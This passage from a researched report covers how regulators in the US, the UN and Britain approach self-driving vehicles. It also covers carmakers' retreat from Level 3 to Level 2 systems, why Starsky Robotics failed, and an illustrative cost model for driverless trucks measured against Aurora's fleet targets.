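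This bill would also set rules for human fallback. Remote drivers would need commercial licences and have to work in the United States. A Level 3 truck would need a driver in its seat. Time spent monitoring an automated truck would count towards the legal limit on driving hours, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Starsky's remote drivers monitored trucks on the highway, so that rule would have limited how long each driver could work.

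Only a House committee had passed the bill, despite Mondaq's headline. The full House had not voted on it by early December, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms* (2026) predicted that the next Congress would take it up in 2027. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee, has said he won't start from scratch, but Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that campaigners want him to abandon the bill, partly because they fear a rapid rollout of untested vehicles.

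NHTSA is working on a different kind of check. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, with final rules before President Trump's term ends. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he says a maker should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Outsiders could repeat such tests, but a fixed test covers only situations the regulator has thought of, and developers may tune their software to pass it. A safety case has to address the remaining situations, so the tests would be a useful addition to a reviewed safety case but a poor replacement for it.

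### The UN rules and Britain

The United Nations forum adopted a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation in June 2026. Under the UN Regulation, a national authority approves a vehicle before sale, and other participating countries accept that approval. The Global Technical Regulation can also work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A safety case may therefore get an official review in one country but not in another, even if both adopt the UN's technical requirements.

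The global version requires virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after launch (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The maker must also have its safety management independently audited and prove that its test methods, including simulation, are credible (Alvarez, *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Requiring credible simulation addresses the weakness of the 300,000 simulated cut-ins, where one wrong assumption could undermine every result.

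The new regulation would take effect in January 2027 if it follows the same timetable as the higher speed limit in Regulation 157, which took effect about seven months after the forum agreed to it. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls them the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

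Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires the government to set safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is harder to meet than the American average, and harder to measure, because crash statistics don't record how many miles careful drivers cover. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

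HORIBA MIRA's earlier proposal shows how a British regulator could check a restricted system. The manufacturer would submit a safety case report for the vehicle, and the operator would submit another for the route. These reports would summarise the evidence, because a regulator might be unable to scrutinise the full safety cases. For a truck with Starsky's design, the manufacturer would have to show that it stays safe when the data link fails. The operator would have to show that the route has somewhere to stop and that its remote drivers are rested and trained.

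## Whether a restricted domain pays and can be widened

A restricted operating domain means a developer has less to prove, but it also gives customers fewer chances to use the system. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold approved Level 3 cars, and in 2026 both left Level 3 out of their updated flagships.

### Level 3 in traffic jams

In December 2021 Mercedes became the first car maker to meet the international requirements for Level 3, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. It began offering Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for dense traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. The American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American customers had to buy the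 hardware and then pay $2,500 a year to use it. Excluding the hardware, a commuter who used it for 100 hours a year in suitable traffic would have paid $25 per hour of use, and one who used it for 20 hours would have paid $125.

BMW launched Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. It cost €6,000 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. TechRider.ro reported that BMW would drop it with the April 2026 update of the 7 Series.

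Mercedes gave weak demand and high production costs as its reasons. Its technical chief, Jörg Burzer, has since conceded that Drive Pilot came too early and that a company sometimes has to first find out what customers want. Mercedes also ended its contract with Luminar, which made the system's lidar, because Luminar had not met the terms. Luminar later declared bankruptcy. BMW's system needed expensive lidar too.

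In Europe, regulation did not limit either system to the speed at which it was sold, since UN Regulation 157 has allowed Level 3 at up to 130 km/h since January 2023. To offer a faster system, the makers would have had to build it and prove it safe, and they had few paying customers to cover the expense.

In 2025 Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Fiat and Peugeot, announced that a Level 3 version of its AutoDrive system was ready for mass production, then halted it. Fakti.bg's *Stellantis announces autopilot with two pluses* attributes the halt to an uncertain market and tight regulations. Stellantis now plans to launch a system with Wayve's software in North America in 2028. Its chief executive, Antonio Filosa, expects the partnership to cut costs and shorten a development cycle of about 24 months, according to TradingPedia's *Stellantis Sees Wayve Alliance Cutting ADAS Costs* (2026).

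All three companies have turned to Level 2. Makers often call the new systems "Level 2++", a marketing term for a car that steers itself on many kinds of road while the driver constantly watches the road. Drivers get help on far more of each trip than before, but they can no longer read while travelling. BMW's Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and costs €1,450 in a package with city functions. Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro also handles junctions, turns and traffic lights, and German customers should be able to order it in the first half of 2027.

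Mercedes is developing a successor eyes-off system, MB.Drive Pilot, for speeds of up to 130 km/h and a wider range of weather. In early 2026 a spokesperson expected a more useful system within two or three years, but Burzer gave no date when he discussed it in October. At 130 km/h a car needs almost twice the braking distance it needs at 95, so Mercedes can't simply raise the limit again. Burzer expects Level 4 in the company's private cars only after 2030. General Motors announced in October 2025, and Ford in January 2026, that they would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028.

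### Whether the return to Level 2 raises the risk

Suppose an owner drives 10,000 kilometres of motorway a year, 500 of them in jams slow enough for the old Level 3 systems. If crashes are equally likely on every kilometre, a Level 3 system that never crashed would prevent 5 per cent of the owner's crashes. A Level 2 system used for all 10,000 kilometres would prevent as many if it made driving 5 per cent safer. But if boredom made the owner 10 per cent more likely to crash with the Level 2 system than without it, there would be 16 per cent more crashes than with the Level 3 system.

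The effect of the switch therefore depends mostly on how safe supervised driving is compared with ordinary driving, and very little on how good the Level 3 systems were. Supervised driving may be safer because a Level 2 car can correct a driver who drifts out of the lane and use its camera to detect and warn one who looks away. But people are poor at monitoring a reliable machine, and an unnoticed mistake at 130 km/h involves 4.7 times the kinetic energy of one at 60 km/h. An owner who has got used to reading in a Level 3 car may also be tempted to read in the Level 2 car that replaces it.

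A Level 2 car at motorway speed is probably more dangerous per kilometre than a Level 3 car in a jam. But the switch may not cause more crashes, because many owners already used older Level 2 systems on the rest of the motorway. Crash rates for the same models on the same roads, with and without the new systems, would be much better evidence than either argument.

### Why Starsky ran out of money

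Mercedes could withdraw an option that sold poorly, but Starsky had no other product. It raised $20.3 million, compared with about $298 million for TuSimple and $200 million for Plus.ai, two rival developers of self-driving trucks. *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) reports that a further $20 million funding round collapsed in November 2019. Starsky then furloughed most of its staff.

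Seltz-Axmacher mainly blamed timing. He wrote that investors had lost patience with artificial intelligence that did not work as promised, and that those who remained preferred rivals' more visible features to Starsky's safety work. FreightWaves quotes his account of a January 2019 meeting where he and two colleagues looked for a way to make safety exciting enough for the press. They had pitched the company's safety assessment to a reporter, who wrote mostly about the remote driving.

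Investors also disliked Starsky's plan to run the trucks itself. Seltz-Axmacher concluded that they would choose a $1 billion business with a 90 per cent margin over a $5 billion business with a 50 per cent margin. If those figures are annual revenue, they would be choosing $900 million of profit over $2.5 billion. That makes more sense if they doubted that a trucking company could ever earn a 50 per cent margin. Aurora has since moved towards the model they wanted, in which customers own the trucks and subscribe to the driving system.

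Seltz-Axmacher had an obvious interest in an explanation that didn't blame his design, and there are other possible ones. Starsky also ran an ordinary trucking business, which at one point had 33 trucks and 20 drivers. FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations* cites a December 2019 email in which Starsky told its drivers that falling freight rates had caused it to operate at a loss. The article also mentions an internal memo that named Tesla, Cruise, Amazon, Embark and Nikola as interested buyers, but none of them bought the company. Several of these firms had engineers who could judge the safety work, so investors' ignorance can't be the whole explanation, although the firms may have had other reasons not to buy.

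The closure is also weak evidence against remote driving or simple software, because companies with a variety of other designs failed too. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the industry in the early 2020s as a "graveyard of failed startups". Seltz-Axmacher thought that no business should depend on artificial intelligence to make safe decisions. Aurora's learned planner now hauls freight with nobody in the cab, which counts against his technical forecast, but Aurora still loses far more money than it earns.

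### A cost model for one truck

A driverless truck saves the driver's pay but adds other costs. The model below compares it with an ordinary truck on the same trip. The dollar amounts are invented for illustration. The figure of 20 trucks per remote worker comes from Starsky's hope that one person could monitor 18 to 20, and the million-mile hardware life is the design life of the hardware Aurora launched in July 2026.

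| Item | Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the cab | Pay and benefits of $0.90 a mile | Saves $0.90 a mile |
| Remote staff | $44 an hour, 20 trucks per person, 55 miles per hour | Costs $0.04 a mile |
| Added hardware | $100,000, used for 1 million miles | Costs $0.10 a mile |
| Transfer yards | $100 at each end for the yard and a local driver | Costs $200 a trip |

For a trip of *d* miles, the saving in dollars is:

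(0.90 − 0.04 − 0.10) × d − 200 = 0.76d − 200

The truck breaks even at 263 miles. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time on a 240-mile trip, about the distance from Dallas to Houston, and a 600-mile trip, about the distance from Fort Worth to El Paso.

| Assumption changed | 240 miles | 600 miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$18 | $256 |
| Driver's pay 20% lower | −$61 | $148 |
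| Hardware costs twice as much | −$42 | $196 |
| 5 trucks per remote worker | −$46 | $184 |
| 1 truck per remote worker | −$200 | −$200 |
| Each transfer costs twice as much | −$218 | $56 |
| Remote worker drives for half an hour at each end instead | $138 | $412 |
| Truck drives itself from door to door | $182 | $456 |

Lowering the cost of the two ends is the only change in the table that turns the short route's loss into a profit. On the long route, the number of trucks per remote worker determines profitability only when it falls below about two. Starsky therefore didn't need one person to watch 20 trucks, since five would have provided most of the benefit. Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote agent on duty, but its agents only give advice.

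Remote driving at the ends of the route is worth $156 a trip in this model, which is a good commercial argument for Starsky's design. A developer must weigh that against the cost of proving that a person can safely drive a loaded truck through streets over a data link. Aurora is trying to remove the transfer yards by having its software drive to customers' sites. Aurora announced that its customer Value Truck plans to use driverless trucks on two long routes and move its own drivers to local freight, so Value Truck will still pay people for the short trips for now.

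The model leaves out fuel. Aurora (2026) claims that its system could reduce fuel use by up to 32 per cent, but that figure is a maximum and unsuitable for budgeting.

### The value of night and rain

The model also leaves out how many trips a truck can make. Aurora's main commercial argument is that software doesn't have to stop and sleep. VnExpress' *Aurora mở rộng tuyến xe tải tự hành đến Texas* describes a company case study in which a human driver completes three 1,000-mile trips a week between Fort Worth and Phoenix, while Aurora's truck completes eight. The driverless truck earns about $16,400 a week at a margin of about 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the human-driven truck.

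A narrow domain can cancel this advantage. Aurora says bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40 per cent of the time in 2025. If a truck could drive only by day, its eight trips a week would fall to about four. If bad weather then stopped it 40 per cent of the time, it would average 2.4 trips, fewer than the human driver, and an expensive truck would be parked for most of the week. The sample domain for a truck like Starsky's, with no night driving and no rain, would have had this problem, although such restrictions make the safety case easiest.

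Eight trips a week is optimistic, because at 60 miles per hour the truck would be moving for 133 of the week's 168 hours, with little more than four hours between trips for loading, fuel and inspection. Aurora's sales target implies fewer trips. Rallies' *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* (2026) reports that the company expects 200 trucks to bring in $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At the case study's rate of $2.05 a mile, a truck would earn that in 195,000 miles, less than half the annual distance of eight trips a week. The comparison is rough, because some customers may pay only a subscription.

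The savings must also pay for the engineers. Aurora lost $234 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $3 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). In the model, 600-mile trips save about 43 cents a mile. If Aurora kept all of that saving and each truck drove 200,000 miles a year, it would need about 11,000 trucks to cover losses at the third-quarter rate. Those trucks would make about 10,000 trips a day, probably far more than there is demand for on any single route. On the same assumptions, a company that spent $10 million a year would need only about 120 trucks. This is the best commercial argument for a small team with simple software, provided that such a team can finish the safety case on that budget, which Starsky did not get the chance to show.

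### Aurora's targets and its fleet

Aurora is far from 11,000 trucks, and it has missed earlier targets. ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* (2024) reported that the company had moved the start of driverless service from the end of 2024 to April 2025. Aurora also planned to reach Phoenix in 2025 and did so in early 2026. These delays were short by industry standards.

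The fleet-size target looks harder to meet. In July 2026 Aurora was operating 25 trucks, only a handful of which were the new International model that runs without an observer. Urmson expected "a couple of hundred" by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). In October, late parts and component quality checks slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). On 4 December the investor article *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026) still put the number of driverless trucks, built or in the fleet, at just over 20, though this may be the October figure. Aurora planned to add 20 a week from the start of December. At that rate it would have about 100 by the end of the year and reach 200 in early February.

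Aurora and its partner Roush expect to be able to fit out just over 1,000 trucks a year, far too few to meet the target of 30,000 by the end of 2030. Aurora's next hardware, designed for truck makers' own assembly lines, should enter production in the second half of 2027. Aurora would then have to add more than 8,000 trucks a year to meet the target.

Whether a restricted domain pays and can be widened depends on truck makers and customers as well as on software. Volvo plans to start driverless operations with factory-built trucks in early 2027, while PACCAR has no plans yet to take people out of the cab. Charger Logistics has signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to 500 trucks in 2027 and 2028.

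### Extending a narrow domain or removing supervision

Aurora widens its domain one release at a time. After its first route, it added night driving, then El Paso, and finally Phoenix together with bad weather. Before the last of these releases, in early 2026, it ran more than four million tests, about one and a half times the 2.7 million it had cited in 2025 for a single route. Test counts are a crude measure, but these suggest that much of the earlier work carried over. Aurora also needs only one manual drive to map a new route, with little or no human help afterwards.

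Kodiak started with an even narrower domain, hauling for an oilfield supplier in the Permian Basin. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that it had 10 driverless trucks there after the third quarter of 2025 and expected to launch long-haul driverless service in the second half of 2026. In October 2026 its first such runs, for IKEA, were still months away. Moving from private oilfield roads to a public interstate evidently required more new evidence than Aurora needed to add another Texas highway. A developer can also lose part of its domain, as Waymo did when it had to withdraw from freeways after a year.

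Wayve, Tesla and the car makers that have returned to Level 2 take the opposite approach. They sell a system that drives on many kinds of road while the customer supervises, and hope to remove the supervision later. The commercial advantage is large, because the product earns money before anyone has proved that it can drive alone, and the customer provides the fallback for free. Expansion to new models can also be quick. Engineers installed Wayve's software in a test Jeep in less than two months. BMW's approval lets it sell its Level 2 system in 60 countries.

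Removing the supervisor is difficult because the developer must either replace the driver's protection on every road at once or start in a smaller area. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, while its customers still supervise the software in their own cars.

By late 2026, developers that extended a narrow domain had driven far more miles without human supervision than developers of general systems. Waymo accounted for almost all of those miles, with more than 200 times the unsupervised miles that Tesla claimed. The general systems served more roads and customers, but almost all of those customers still had to watch the road.
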